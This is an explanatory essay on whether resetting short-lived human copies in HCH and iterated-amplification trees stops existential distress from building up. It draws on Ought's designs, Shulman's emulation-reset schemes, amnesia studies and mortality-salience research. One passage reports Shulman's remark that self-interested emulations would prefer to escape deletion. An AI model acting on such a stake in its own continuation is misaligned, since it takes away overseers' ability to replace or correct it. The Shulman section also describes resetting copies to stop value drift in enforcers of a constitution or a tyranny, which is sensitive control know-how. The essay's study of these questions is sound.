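# Does resetting short-lived human copies prevent cumulative existential distress?

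## How an amplification tree uses and resets human copies

Humans Consulting HCH (HCH) is an idealized procedure for answering difficult questions. A person receives a question and may ask copies of themselves for help, and those copies may ask further copies. AI safety researchers became interested in HCH as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too large or too technical for one person to judge. The questions and sub-questions form a branching structure called the amplification tree, with one copy working on each. A copy works for a single session, which lasts from about 15 minutes to a day in the proposals, and then gives its answer to the copy that asked. Every session begins from the same mental condition, called the start state, and the reset returns the copy's mind to that state, keeping nothing from earlier sessions.

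Some of the questions people would want such a tree to answer are grim, such as how an AI system might cause a catastrophe or what makes a life worth continuing. A person who spent months on them might develop existential distress, meaning fear, despair or disorientation. Resetting a copy after each day's work might prevent that distress from building up, depending on what the tree erases and what it keeps. The people who designed these trees wrote about the quality of the answers, so most claims about the copies' mood are inferences from the design.

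### Hugh and the machine

The definition comes from *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a post on the forum LessWrong by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. The post describes a hypothetical man called Hugh, who has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of Hugh, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Christiano thought this was the best precise statement available of "a human's enlightened judgment", but he conceded that it had plenty of problems.

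Readers immediately noticed that if Hugh responds to a hard question by asking the machine, every copy does the same and nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some strategies fail this way and described one that doesn't, in which Hugh answers whatever he can and splits a question only when it is too complicated for him. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it with three lemmas, and ask for each of them. The copy who receives the first lemma might need three smaller ones, and a copy further down might find one of those easy and write out the proof. Vaniver added that the tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times, because the branches don't communicate.

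Another worry concerned chains of questions that never reach an easy case. The commenter cousin_it pointed out that the definition then allows many solutions, including one in which the machine returns an answer that brainwashes its reader into returning the same answer. paulfchristiano agreed, and said that ruling out a bad solution would take work. A tree of finite depth avoids this problem because the copies at the bottom have nobody left to consult.

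Nobody can imitate Hugh perfectly or run endless copies of him, but Christiano also defined versions that a computer could run. In one, a prediction algorithm replaces the machine and predicts what a person would write after consulting that same algorithm. A "copy" can therefore be an emulated person (a computer simulation of a particular mind), a prediction of what that person would write, or a model trained to imitate the person. Whether any of these feels anything is a separate question. The original human is the living person on whom they are all based.

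### Training a model to give the tree's answers

Iterated amplification is a training method that aims to produce the answers HCH would give, without running the whole tree. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines its imitative form using Amp(M), the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Giving the human access to M is called amplification, and training M to reproduce the answers from Amp(M) is called distillation. The newly trained M then serves as the next assistant, and the cycle repeats.

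A full algorithm came from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They call the human H and the model X, and run four processes side by side:

1. H receives a question Q and asks a first sub-question Q₁, to which X returns a sub-answer A₁. After k such exchanges H writes a final answer A. The system stores the whole transcript, (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
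2. A second model, H′, learns from these transcripts to predict what H does: which sub-questions H asks and which final answer H gives.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of X, and the system records each question with its answer.
4. X learns to produce those answers directly.

At the start, X answers at random and doesn't help the human. The human can still answer some easy questions alone, and X learns those answers. The human can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones that X can now answer, and X learns the results. At each stage, the human with several copies of X does a little better than X alone, and X is trained to match that performance, which improves as X does.

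Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-coded algorithm stood in for the human. It supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions, depending on the task, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The result shows that the loop can run stably and learn, but it is not evidence that people can break up real questions in this way, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

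If all goes well, the final model approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H. This matters for the question of distress because training never assembles that team. Each round takes a single step of decomposition, and the resulting model will generally not follow the steps of the tree and may reach its answers in a quite different way. A billion people would actually be working at their desks only if the tree were made of emulated people. In a real run, the only person certain to do the thinking is the original human, whose decisions H′ learns to predict.

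### One question, from workspace to reset

The research organisation Ought studied how to divide thinking into small pieces. Its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the example "What is 351 * 5019?". Everything a copy sees is in its workspace, which holds the question, a body for sub-questions and their answers, and eventually the reply. The first copy writes a sub-question in the body, asking for 300 × 5019. A second copy opens its own workspace, which has that sub-question at the top and doesn't mention 351. It may split the problem again or simply do the sum, and its reply, 1,505,700, appears in the first copy's workspace. Suppose the first copy then asks for 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019 and gets back 250,950 and 5,019. It adds the three answers, replies 1,761,669, and its session ends. The three helpers' sessions ended when they replied.

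Larger questions are split up in the same way. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system, which splits into questions about usefulness, cost and possible risks. The question about usefulness leads to narrower ones about the capacity of particular routes, and a copy at that level may see only a request to correct some figures for measurement error. If the top question were instead whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe (an invented example), many copies would likewise get dull technical fragments, but others would get questions about the deaths.

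If the first copy's clock runs while others work, everything below it in the tree must finish within its 15 minutes, which defeats the purpose of delegating. Pure HCH avoids this by freezing the person until the sub-answer arrives. For real workers, Ought considered pausing the clock, but a worker who waits has more time to think. A worker could also write a small program to combine the sub-answers, then leave. Ought preferred a relay in which one worker handles everything up to the first sub-question and a new worker takes over each time a sub-answer arrives. Any thoughts a worker hasn't written down are lost at the handover, so a single job contains several resets.

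The sessions are short for reasons of efficiency and control, so sparing the worker distress would be a side effect. Ought's *Factored Cognition* investigates whether small, mostly context-free contributions from people who don't know the big picture can add up to the solution of a hard problem. In 15 minutes with a computer, a person can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, but cannot learn an unfamiliar field of physics. If short contributions do add up, harder problems require more of them rather than abler or more patient people. Christiano and colleagues also expected a model to need much less data to learn how a person splits questions and combines answers than to learn whole tasks. A workspace of fixed size keeps the range of situations a copy can meet finite, and for security reasons some designs also limit how much a copy can read.

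### What outlives a session

How much survives the end of a session depends on which mechanisms the tree uses, and Ought describes several. The plainest is iteration, a line of workers on one task. Each receives the task x, the number of calls still to come, and the previous worker's partial answer. For three workers Ought writes

f(x, n=3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

which one reads from the inside out. The innermost worker starts from a blank answer with two calls remaining, the next improves on the result, and the last one finishes it. Each can leave notes for a successor, provided there is time to write them and time to read them. The effect is of someone who thinks for a very long time and forgets everything every quarter of an hour except what is on the page.

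With recursion, each worker can call others, so the line of workers becomes a tree. Each sub-question comes with a budget that limits how many further calls it can trigger. Without that limit, the scheme is HCH. When material is too long for one workspace, such as a book or a list of a million items, a copy sees a pointer to it, which the copy can open or pass on unread.

In the version described so far, called weak HCH, each copy answers one question and is then gone. Strong HCH lets a copy go back to a helper it has already consulted. In Ought's notation, the first copy creates a helper and gets a reference to it, @1. It sends the helper a message and receives a reply along with a new reference, @2, which stands for the helper after that exchange. A follow-up to @2 yields @3. The earlier references stay valid, so the first copy can return to @1 or @2 repeatedly. It can also include references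 to helpers and data in its messages. People often use "HCH" for the weak form, though Christiano now uses it for the strong one.

An emulated helper resumed at @2 remembers the first message, so it does not begin from the start state. If that message frightened it, the fright is part of the saved state from which each later resumption begins. This is a direct inference from the design. Resumable copies make a tree more capable, but they forget less than copies that begin from the start state each time.

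Text can last much longer than any copy. Ought also discusses workspaces that stay open after the reply, so that later workers can keep improving them and the changes can spread to neighbouring workspaces. A command it calls reflection lets a copy inspect the tree of workspaces, in some versions including those above its own. Caching, by contrast, reduces the number of sessions. If a worker has already answered a question, the system returns the stored answer without calling anyone.

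### What "reset" means for a person, a simulation and a model

"Reset" can refer to operations on very different things. With an emulated mind, the operator would save its state once and load that file at the start of every session, so every copy would begin in exactly the same condition, with no trace of earlier sessions. This is the kind of reset assumed in HCH, and nobody can perform it today.

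Living workers cannot be reset because, as Ought explains, we cannot store a particular person's state at one point in time and resume from it several times. Ought instead has a different worker handle the next message. That worker reads the same workspace, which must contain enough information to put both workers in roughly comparable mental states. The new worker has no memory of the earlier session, but the previous worker still remembers it and may return for another shift the next day.

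Resetting a language model means clearing its context, the text it uses to produce its next words. Nothing from the last conversation remains there unless someone copies it in. A reset doesn't change the model's learned parameters, but iterated amplification does, because it trains the model on answers from the previous round. A model can therefore start a session with an empty context while its parameters still reflect thousands of earlier sessions.

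### A tree of a billion days

The comments under Christiano's post supply a tree with definite numbers. Cousin_it proposed ten levels, ten questions from each copy to the level below, and one day of thinking per copy, and asked what was the hardest problem such a set-up could solve. The top level has one copy, the next has ten, and the tenth has a billion. Together they make

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1) / 9 = 1,111,111,111

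sessions, counting one per copy. That is about three million years of human work, and nine-tenths of it takes place on the bottom level, among copies who ask nobody anything. If every copy sent out its ten questions together and the copies worked at human speed, the whole tree could finish in about ten days. If each waited for one sub-answer before asking for the next, it would take the full three million years. No copy lives through more than one day of thinking in either case.

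paulfchristiano estimated that the tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if it has pointers. He added that this depends on the human, that it is hard to know, and that most people are less optimistic. Cousin_it, who was less optimistic, objected that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe the typical days of people at different levels of the tree. The thread contains no answer to that request.

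The objection is serious, and it applies beyond physics. If a copy learns some calculus during its one-day session, the next copy starts without it. Knowledge can therefore build up across the tree only in the text that copies pass to each other, and a new copy must be able to use that text within a day. Forgetting might keep dread from carrying over from one day to the next, but it also erases what the copy understood. The more a designer does to save that understanding, with notes, open workspaces or resumable copies, the less complete the forgetting becomes.

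### Language-model agents that delegate

Trees of human copies remain hypothetical, but language-model agents already delegate work to other agents in a similar way, without copying a person. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described in 2026 how OpenAI trains its models to act as sub-agents under an orchestrating agent. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, sub-agents can also message their peers directly. This is closer to strong HCH than to weak HCH, in which a copy communicates only with its parent and its helpers.

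The security team at Slack, the workplace messaging company, built an investigation system called Spear in which agents start without the message history of earlier calls and rely on channels that carry summaries. The engineers, quoted second-hand by sysdesign-wiki, say they might not want the full history even if context were unlimited, because accumulated history could make an agent respond worse to new information. Their argument is about software performance, but it is a practical example of people choosing a reset to clear away what has accumulated, while keeping a written summary so that the work can continue.

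Other systems let agents share far more. Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, reported on a DeepMind experiment in which 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. The agents had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library that stored the source file of each successful submission. An agent in such a group can start with an empty context and be reading what dozens of others have written a few steps later.

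## What cumulative distress is and why a reset should prevent it

Distress is existential when it comes from thinking about death, meaning, identity, reality or catastrophe. For example, a copy that becomes frightened while estimating how many people an engineered virus would kill has existential distress, but a copy that is irritable because its simulated chair is uncomfortable does not.

### Distress, tiredness and gloomy conclusions

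Fatigue can look like dread from outside, because a tired copy and a frightened one may both write short, careless answers. But fatigue comes from working for a long time on any subject, so a copy that has done only long multiplication for ten hours will be tired. Shortening the session therefore reduces fatigue directly, though it may do little about dread, which can start in the first five minutes.

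Distress is also separate from a change of belief. A copy might conclude that human extinction is more likely than it had thought and remain calm, while another dreads a danger whose size it had always estimated correctly. Whoever runs the tree has good reason to distinguish the two, because the gloomy conclusion may be what they asked for, and they will want the copy to write it down and send it up the tree before the reset.

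Existential distress is not a diagnosis either. Clinicians diagnose depression partly by how long the symptoms last and how much they interfere with a person's life. A copy that exists for one day could spend most of it in despair and never meet a criterion that requires weeks of symptoms. If copies can feel anything, that despair would be just as unpleasant without the diagnosis.

Fear can pass within hours and still leave a person changed. Repeated frights might make someone easier to frighten, even if they feel calm in between. These passing states would then have produced a lasting disposition to become afraid on most days and for small reasons. To prevent distress from building up, a reset would have to clear the fear and also undo any new disposition to be afraid.

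Cumulative distress is distress that is greater in a later session because of what happened in earlier ones. Suppose copies rate their distress from 0 to 10 at the end of each session (all the scores in this section are invented). Scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3 over four sessions show distress that recurs but doesn't accumulate. Scores of 3, 5, 6 and 7 look like accumulation, but the copies may just have received grimmer questions each time. An operator could check by giving the fourth session's question to a fresh copy that sees nothing from the earlier sessions. If that copy also scores 7, the distress hasn't accumulated. If it scores 3, the other four points came from the earlier sessions.

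### A person who thinks for centuries

The appeal of resets is clearest beside the main alternative, which is to let one simulated person think for a very long time. Christiano (2012) made an early proposal of this kind in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI system a way to find out what is good, instead of a list of good things. Christiano didn't think his version solved the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI system pursued it without restrictions.

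*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the idea, summarises it. Someone makes a mathematical model of a single human brain and specifies an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The AI system's goal is the utility function the brain arrives at, meaning a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. The definition is precise even if nobody runs the simulation. The post compares it to defining a number as the count of primes below some enormous figure, which is easy to write down and very hard to compute. A comment under *Human minds are fragile*, a LessWrong discussion, describes obtaining the brain model by putting a human in a box, recording what goes in and what comes out, and taking the simplest model that fits the record. The commenter thought later ideas had mostly superseded this one.

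The blog post mainly objects that the result could depend heavily on choices that look technical, such as whether to model hunger. Being hungry makes the author less charitable and less sharp, which is a reason to leave it out. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to be part of what empathy rests on, which is a reason to include it. Over hundreds of subjective years, each such choice could change the conclusions a lot. The length of the simulation is another such choice, and the author doubts that anybody has good intuitions about it.

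Critics of indirect normativity have also worried that the ideal environment might badly twist the people inside it, in ways that nobody outside can yet predict. One reply is that the people inside can foresee this risk as well as anyone. They could seal off part of the process, let some copies pursue a risky line of thought there, and examine those copies before trusting what they wrote. The critics answer that the people inside might recognise the danger only after they had altered themselves.

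This last point applies strongly to distress, although the critics had values and judgement in mind. Someone who has come to despair over two hundred years is badly placed to judge whether the despair is reasonable, and the person they were at the start is no longer there to ask. In a tree of short sessions, that person is always available. Supporters of HCH sometimes describe the tree as a substitute for one human thinking for a very long time, though they admit that nobody knows whether it would work as one. If it did, it would provide centuries of thought without anyone having to live through them.

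### Restoring a worker to a trusted state

The closest published argument for resets concerns a different problem. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers what an economy of emulated people would be like, starting with productivity. People work much less well when they are tired, distracted or bored, so an operator could regularly save an emulation's state and identify the moment when it was at its best. For each short task, the operator would start a copy from that moment, let it do the task, and delete it to make room for the next. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour, but it would require deleting enormous numbers of short-lived emulations.

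Shulman then used the same method to keep workers trustworthy. Copies of one person start with the same loyalties, but different experiences could change what they value. In his scheme, the copies consent to deletion after a limited time, and fresh copies of the same saved state take over, "preventing ideological drift". He thought such copies could staff a whole bureaucracy or police force and enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Teams of copies could also inspect a rival country's weapons and then revert to their saved states, so they could not take home what they had learned.

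Shulman was writing about values and did not discuss dread or despair, but the same mechanism would apply to mood. If a copy is gone before experience can shift its loyalties very far, experience can't gradually wear down its spirits either.

The result then depends on which state the operator saves, because every session begins as calm or as miserable as that state. Shulman (2012) wrote in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable. His 2010 paper had suggested checking this by putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations and by inspecting their software directly. These tests, more thorough than any an employer could give human workers, could also measure distress. An operator could give a few hundred copies the worst questions in the tree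 and see how they were after a day. Since all later copies would start from the same state, the results would be a fair guide to how they would react to similar questions.

Shulman also allowed for jobs that need more learning than one short session permits. The emulation studies for as long as necessary, then the operator saves a new state and makes copies from that. This would meet cousin_it's objection that nobody can learn calculus in a day. But if the subject is human extinction, the months of study may have been distressing, and every copy made from the new state will inherit any distress along with the expertise. Restoring that state would stop the copies from becoming more distressed than the emulation was when it finished studying, but could not make them as calm as it was before it started.

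### The argument in four steps

Applied to distress, the reasoning behind resets goes as follows.

1. Cumulative distress needs carry-over, meaning something that takes the effect of one session into another.
2. The copy's mind is the only thing that can do this.
3. A reset restores that mind to its start state.
4. So distress cannot accumulate from one session to the next.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrower than it may sound, because every copy could still be frightened in every session.

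Cumulative distress requires carry-over almost by definition, since an earlier session can make a later one worse only if something connects them. A copy that knows it is part of a tree can work out, without any carry-over, that thousands of others have probably faced the same terrible question, and it may find the thought unbearable. But the first copy to run could think the same about the copies still to come, so the horror would be there from the beginning and would not grow over successive sessions.

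The claim that only the mind can carry distress is much weaker, and in most designs it is false. Copies read what other copies have written, and a frightened copy may write something that frightens its readers. In iterated amplification, the model's parameters can carry distress too. The claim strictly holds only for a copy that gets its question from outside the tree and reads nothing that another copy wrote. Even the copies on the bottom level read a question written by the copy above them. A defender of resets can argue instead that the mind is the main carrier of distress. That would imply that resets reduce the accumulation of distress, but would leave open by how much.

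### Erasing a memory is not the same as restoring a mind

Resetting an emulated copy necessarily restores its earlier state of mind, as long as the saved file includes everything that affects how the copy feels. People who think of a reset as forgetting can miss that it has to restore more than memories. Research on people with amnesia gives some idea of what happens when the memory of an upsetting event disappears and the rest of the mind carries on.

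Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, compared five patients who had severe damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain with five healthy people. The hippocampus is critical for moving short-term memories into long-term storage, and without it new memories disappear (Medical Xpress, 2010). On one day the patients watched sad film clips, including a funeral from *Steel Magnolias* and scenes of dementia from *The Notebook*, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event in people with amnesia*. On another day they watched comic ones.

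Five to ten minutes after the clips ended, the patients took a memory test. Most remembered only a handful of details and some remembered none, while the healthy participants recalled six to eight times as many, according to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*. The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their feelings before the clips, straight after them, after the memory test, and about half an hour later. The patients were still sad well after they had forgotten most or all of the details. One woman cried for several minutes at the sad clips and later could not recall any details of them, but her sadness lasted for well over half an hour.

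Feinstein acknowledged that five people is a very small sample, but pointed out that all five showed the effect. Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014) later studied a much more common cause of memory loss in *Feelings Without Memory in Alzheimer Disease*, comparing 17 patients who probably had Alzheimer's disease with 17 healthy people. Four of the patients could remember nothing about the films. All four still reported feeling sad after the memory test, and three were still sad 30 minutes later, according to Discover's *The memory fades the emotion remains*.

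In the 2010 study, sadness unexpectedly lasted longer in the patients with amnesia than in the healthy volunteers, which is more troubling for anyone who would reset a worker by deleting memories. Feinstein suggested that the patients couldn't deal with the feeling because they didn't know where it came from. One of them said that when she felt really sad she had to find out why, and that such feelings "don't go away". Merel Kindt, a researcher who had used a drug to dull people's learned fear of spider pictures, found the data strong but was disappointed that nobody had tested Feinstein's explanation. She thought it would have been easy to give the volunteers a reason for their lingering sadness and see whether it helped, National Geographic reported. If Feinstein is right, a copy that lost its memories but kept its mood might be worse off than one that kept both.

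Like a mood, a learned aversion can outlast the memory of what caused it. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* recounts a case from about a century ago in which the psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked a patient with amnesia as he shook her hand. Some time later she was reluctant to shake his hand, although she had no specific recollection of the pin. She had kept a disposition that could affect her behaviour even when she was calm. *Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy for people without episodic memory, cites research showing that people with profound amnesia can learn the emotional value of an experience and make decisions on that basis. A copy with only its memories deleted might similarly become evasive about a topic that had once upset it, without being able to explain why.

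In the shortest proposals, a copy works for 15 minutes. If an operator deleted only the memory of a session and started the next one straight away, sadness that lasted half an hour would run through the next two sessions. If sessions lasted a day, the sadness would probably fade before the next one, although nobody knows how long these feelings can last. Neither study shows that distress builds up. The researchers measured how long sadness lasted after people watched films, not whether a person who contemplates extinction every day gets a little worse each time.

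These cases don't count against restoring a complete saved state, which would remove the patient's sadness and the caution of Claparède's patient along with the memories. But they suggest that a complete state may have to include the body as well as the brain. National Geographic mentions the state of the body as one possible clue that helped the patients hold on to their feelings. If so, an operator who restored a simulated brain but left the simulated body running, with its fast pulse and stress hormones, might start a copy that was afraid before it had read anything. The critic of Christiano's 2012 proposal was troubled by the question of which parts of the body to simulate, and the operator would then also have to decide which parts to reset.

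### How much difference a reset makes

A simple equation shows how the carriers combine. Let D(n) be the distress at the end of session n, on an arbitrary scale, and suppose that

D(n) = c · D(n−1) + s

Here s is the new distress that each session adds, and c is the share of the previous session's distress that carries over. Take s = 1 and c = 0.9, and start from zero. The first session ends at 1, the second at 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9, the third at 2.71 and the fourth at about 3.44. The increases get smaller, because the amount that fades between sessions grows along with the total. Distress stops rising when the fading cancels out the new distress, which happens at the level D that satisfies D = cD + s. Solving for D gives

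D = s / (1 − c) = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

We can picture the person who thinks for centuries this way, with a day in place of each session. With these numbers, their distress passes 9 on the 22nd day and stays between 9 and 10 for the rest of the three centuries, about 110,000 days.

Now suppose the carry-over is 0.6 through the mind and 0.3 through text. A complete reset removes the 0.6 and leaves the 0.3, so distress levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. If the operator deletes memories but some of the mood survives, an extra 0.2 might remain, and distress would then level off at 2. The table compares these cases with two others.

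| What carries over between sessions | c | Level at which distress settles |
|---|---|---|
| The whole mind, and text | 0.9 | 10 |
| The whole mind, but no text | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| A leftover mood, and text | 0.5 | 2 |
| Text only, after a complete reset | 0.3 | 1.43 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |

Accumulated distress is the amount above the 1 that a single session would cause anyway. The reset removes two-thirds of the carry-over, which reduces accumulated distress by about 95 per cent, from 9 to 0.43. When c is close to 1, distress fades so slowly that even a modest cut in carry-over makes a large difference. This is the strongest argument for resets, since it means they can help a great deal even if they don't solve the whole problem.

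The result also depends on how the 0.9 is divided between the mind and the text. If the mind carried only 0.1 and the text 0.8, distress would settle at 5 after the same complete reset. If the text carried over all the distress of the previous session, so that c was 1 even after the reset, distress would rise by 1 every session and never settle. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The equation also describes a single line of sessions, like Ought's chain of workers who improve one answer in turn. In a tree, where one copy may read ten sub-answers, D(n−1) would have to be replaced by a sum over all of them.

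s does not depend on c. A copy that reads a horrifying question for the first time feels its full effect, however thorough the reset before it. Any fear of the reset would also be part of s. Shulman expected the members of his superorganisms to accept deletion willingly, but observed that emulations who cared mainly about themselves would prefer to escape. He pointed out that on some views of personal identity, being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before is no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. A copy that held such a view would have less to dread at the end of its session than one that thought it was about to die.

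### What "prevents" could mean

The claim that resets prevent cumulative distress could mean any of three things, and the same tree of copies can succeed at one and fail at another.

They might mean that no copy suffers a build-up. A complete reset largely prevents this because each copy has only one session, so none experiences becoming more hopeless every day for a year. Even when text carries some distress along, each copy reads that text from its start state and has at most a day to be upset by it. This may be the most important sense of the word for someone concerned with each copy's welfare.

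They might instead mean that there is less distress in total. Using the same invented numbers, one person who works for 100 sessions without a reset accumulates about 910 units, adding up the level at the end of each session. If nothing carries over, the total for 100 sessions is only 100 units, but the job may then take more than 100 sessions. Copies who remember nothing may need many more, because each must first read enough to understand the problem, and different branches may repeat the same work. If the tree takes 1,000 sessions, the total is 1,000 units, which is more than the single person suffered.

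Or they might mean that distress does not distort the answers, which is closest to what the designers of these trees cared about. Shulman's copies are useful because their judgement on the last day is the same as on the first. But because the copies all begin in the same state, if an hour of dread leads one to overstate a danger, it will tend to do the same to every other copy with a similar question. If three copies each overstate a probability by a tenth, and the copy above them multiplies the three probabilities together, the result is too high by about a third (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331), even though none of the copies was any more distressed than the others.

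## Distress within a single session

Even with a perfect reset, a copy can become distressed before its session ends. How distressed it gets depends on the question it is given, the length of the session, and what it knows about its own position. Psychologists have studied the effect of the question by asking volunteers to think about death for a few minutes, and most of their results show mild upset or none. But the volunteers didn't spend a day on the subject or expect to be deleted afterward.

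### Writing about one's own death

In the standard mortality salience task, participants describe the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses, then write what they think will happen to them as they physically die and afterwards. A comparison group usually answers the same two questions about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. The task comes from research on terror management theory, which holds that people cling to their culture's values and their self-esteem partly to keep the fear of death away.

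Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Mortality Salience on Intergenerational Altruism*, gave the task to 299 Americans recruited online. Of these, 95 wrote about death, 99 about going to the dentist and 105 about shopping for groceries. Immediately afterwards, they rated ten negative feelings, such as distress, fear and nervousness, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The people who had written about death scored 0.33 points higher than the shoppers, or about 0.44 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. They were no more upset than the people who had written about the dentist.

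*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) measured fear after a delay while participants did other tasks. Three of its experiments averaged each person's ratings of four words (anxious, fearful, nervous and afraid) on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Measure | After writing about death | After writing about something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 299 | Negative mood (1–5), at once | 1.72 | 1.78 (dentist), 1.39 (shopping) |
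| Treger and colleagues, second study | 103 | Fear (1–7), after a delay | 1.66 | 1.99 (dental pain) |
| Third study | 230 | Fear (1–7), after a delay | 2.30 | 2.12 (dental pain) |
| Fourth study | 178 | Fear (1–7), after a delay | 2.04 | 2.06 (a break-up or browsing the internet) |

The differences in fear were −0.26, 0.13 and almost zero standard deviations, and none was statistically significant. All the averages were near the bottom of the scale. Participants in the smallest of these experiments earned 35 cents, so some may not have thought carefully about dying.

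In four experiments by one group of psychologists, reminders of death reliably increased negative feelings, especially fear. Many researchers in the field would have expected little change, and *Existential Threat*, a study of soldiers, reports that such reminders usually don't affect how people say they feel. The psychologists had reviewed 336 studies that used the death-reminder task and thought the evidence for that view was weaker than people supposed. They then ran their own experiments with what they considered better measures. *The Effects of Existential Salience on State Anxiety*, a master's thesis by Morger (2014), found that people felt more anxious just after thinking about death or uncertainty than people in a control group did. Morger also listed meaninglessness as a source of existential anxiety. None of these researchers tested its effect, although a tree of copies might well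 receive questions about it.

Physical measurements don't rely on people reporting their feelings accurately. Klackl and Jonas (2019), in *Effects of Mortality Salience on Physiological Arousal*, recorded heart activity, breathing and skin conductance while people wrote about death or dental pain. Arousal rose during the writing and stayed elevated afterwards, but did not differ significantly between the two groups. The body seems to react to unpleasant topics in general, and writing about death for a few minutes may be no more physically stressful than writing about dental pain.

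More vivid material can have a much larger effect. In *How to activate threat perceptions in behavior research*, participants exposed to a COVID-19 health threat scored 24.27 for negative feeling, compared with 11.85 for those in a relaxation condition. The difference is 1.95 standard deviations, more than four times the gap between the death and groceries conditions. Relaxation probably exaggerates the difference, because it may leave people calmer than usual. But a copy that has to read in detail how an engineered virus would kill people is arguably more like the participants who faced the health threat than like someone writing two short paragraphs about death.

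Of these experiments, the first study by Treger and colleagues comes closest to the catastrophe questions in a tree. In it, 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly coming to an end, then set bail for a hypothetical prostitute and rated the author of an essay critical of the United States. The researchers did not measure participants' fear afterwards, so the study cannot show whether thinking about extinction is worse than thinking about one's own death. A trial described in BiotechHunter's *Death Anxiety, Depression and Anxiety* may test lasting harm more directly. It planned to give 128 people either the death questions or the dental-pain questions, to find out whether increasing fear of death also increases depression and general anxiety, and was due to finish in January 2026.

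### The replication that failed

The best-known failure to replicate in this field is *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019; final report 2022), which repeated a classic terror management experiment about something other than distress in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants. The project tested whether replications work better when the original authors help design them, but the original result did not appear with or without their help. Klein and colleagues concluded that the result was either a false positive or depended on conditions that researchers don't yet understand or that no longer exist.

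*Many Labs 4* tested for worldview defence. In a typical experiment, people read an essay that attacks their country and say what they think of its author. The theory predicts that people who have just thought about death will judge the author more harshly. But a terrified person could still rate the author fairly, and a calm person could rate the author harshly, so *Many Labs 4* gives us no reason to think that contemplating death is painless.

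If thoughts of death made people defend their own culture more strongly, every copy with a question about death might become a slightly worse judge of foreigners, critics and unfamiliar moral views, which could lower the quality of the tree's answers. The evidence for such an effect is now fairly weak. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed replications, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) combined 64 results on a related prediction, that thoughts of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but it was statistically indistinguishable from zero under several methods of correcting for publication bias.

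### Fifteen minutes, an hour or a day

Very short sessions might end before fear has time to develop. Terror management researchers have traditionally thought that people first suppress thoughts of death, and that the thoughts return after two to six minutes, once the effort has worn people out. Abeyta, Juhl and Routledge (2014), in *Exploring the effects of self-esteem and mortality salience*, found that death anxiety also increased only after a delay, rather than immediately after a reminder of death, and only in people with low self-esteem.

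Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, found the opposite pattern for thoughts. Some of their 3,447 participants, in 22 laboratories, filled in the missing letters of words such as COFF _ _, which could become "coffin" or "coffee". Others made words from jumbled letters. People who did this immediately after writing about death thought of more death-related words than people who first read an article about a renovated hotel. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a commentary on the experiment, treats the contradiction with the older account as a serious problem for the field.

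The disagreement matters less than it seems for a tree of copies, because the thoughts occur well within the shortest proposed session whether they are strongest immediately or six minutes later. The participants also moved on to other things, like the hotel article, whereas a copy with a question about death must keep thinking about it.

Suppose a copy becomes frightened five minutes into its session and would stay frightened for half an hour, roughly as long as sadness lasted in the amnesia studies. In a 15-minute session, it is afraid for the remaining ten minutes, or two-thirds of its existence. In a one-hour session it is afraid for half the time, and in a ten-hour working day for 5 per cent of the time, provided that nothing frightens it again. The copy with the shortest session therefore has the fewest minutes of fear, but fear takes up the largest share of its time, and the session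 may end before the copy has got used to the subject.

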